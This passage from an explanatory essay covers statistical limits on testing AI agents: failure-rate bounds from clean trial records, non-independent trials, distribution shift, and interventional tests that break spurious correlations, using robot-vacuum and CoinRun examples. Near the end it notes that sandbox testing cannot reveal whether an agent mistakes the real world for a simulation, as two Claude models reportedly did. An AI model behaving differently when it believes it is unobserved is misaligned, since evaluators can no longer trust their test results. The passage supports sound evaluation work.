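
Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of the situations it meets. Its chance of passing n independent trials without a failure is

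(1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that fails in 0.1 per cent or more of trials has at most about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. More generally, the limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many trials.

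This reasoning requires independent trials. If a robot vacuum cleaner completes 600 trials in each of five homes, the tester has 3,000 successes from only five independently chosen homes. The chance of picking five homes where the robot works is (1 − p)⁵, where p is now the share of homes in which it fails. That chance stays above 5 per cent until p reaches 45 per cent, so the clean record is compatible with a robot that fails in nearly half of all homes.

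The limit also applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the trials. Suppose the robot always fails when the hall has a carpet and the charger is on the right, and that this combination has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in each trial. The robot then has a 74 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 trials. If a new customer has this combination in 30 per cent of its buildings, the robot will fail in all of those buildings, even though the test result was correct for the original mix.

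### Tests that break one correlation at a time

A tester who suspects that the agent relies on the carpet can put the charger on the right in a carpeted home. This test is an intervention, and it can provide information that no number of ordinary trials can.

Suppose the tester thinks the robot is equally likely to be following the charger's infrared beam or the carpet. Either rule would lead it to the charger in every ordinary trial, so after 3,000 successes the two rules are still equally likely. In the rearranged home, a robot that follows the beam almost always succeeds, while one that follows the carpet finds the charger only by luck, say one time in 20. A single success there makes the beam rule about 20 times as likely as the carpet rule.

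In the medical example too, the limits of −0.4 and −0.8 already assume perfect knowledge of the training environment, so adding a million more patients of the same kind to the records would not change them. A trial in which every patient took the second drug would show directly how well each treatment works with that drug. An AI that had also learned from this trial would be predictable. Bellot and colleagues prove that experiments on only some of the variables that will change can also tighten the limits.

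This kind of test is weaker if the false rule often succeeds by accident. In CoinRun, a script that only ran and jumped to the right collected about 55 per cent of the moved coins. An agent that looks for coins is therefore at most 1.8 times as likely to collect each coin as one that just runs right. About five collected coins provide as much evidence as one successful trial with the rearranged charger.

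A tester with 3,000 trials could divide them among 20 suspected features, running 150 trials for each in which that feature would mislead a robot that relied on it. If the robot passes them all, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate under each change is below about 2 per cent. This limit is looser than 0.1 per cent, but it covers 20 kinds of home that the ordinary trials might never have included.

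Such tests can only break correlations that testers have thought of and can break. Testing in a sealed sandbox, for example, cannot show whether an agent would mistake the real internet for a simulation, as two Claude models did.

Changing one feature at a time also misses rules that rely on several features. A robot might use the carpet, the mirror and the wallpaper as cues and turn whichever way at least two of them indicate. If the tester changes only the carpet, the other two still indicate the correct turn, and the robot passes. Changing any two would expose the rule, but an environment with many features has far more pairs to test than single features.
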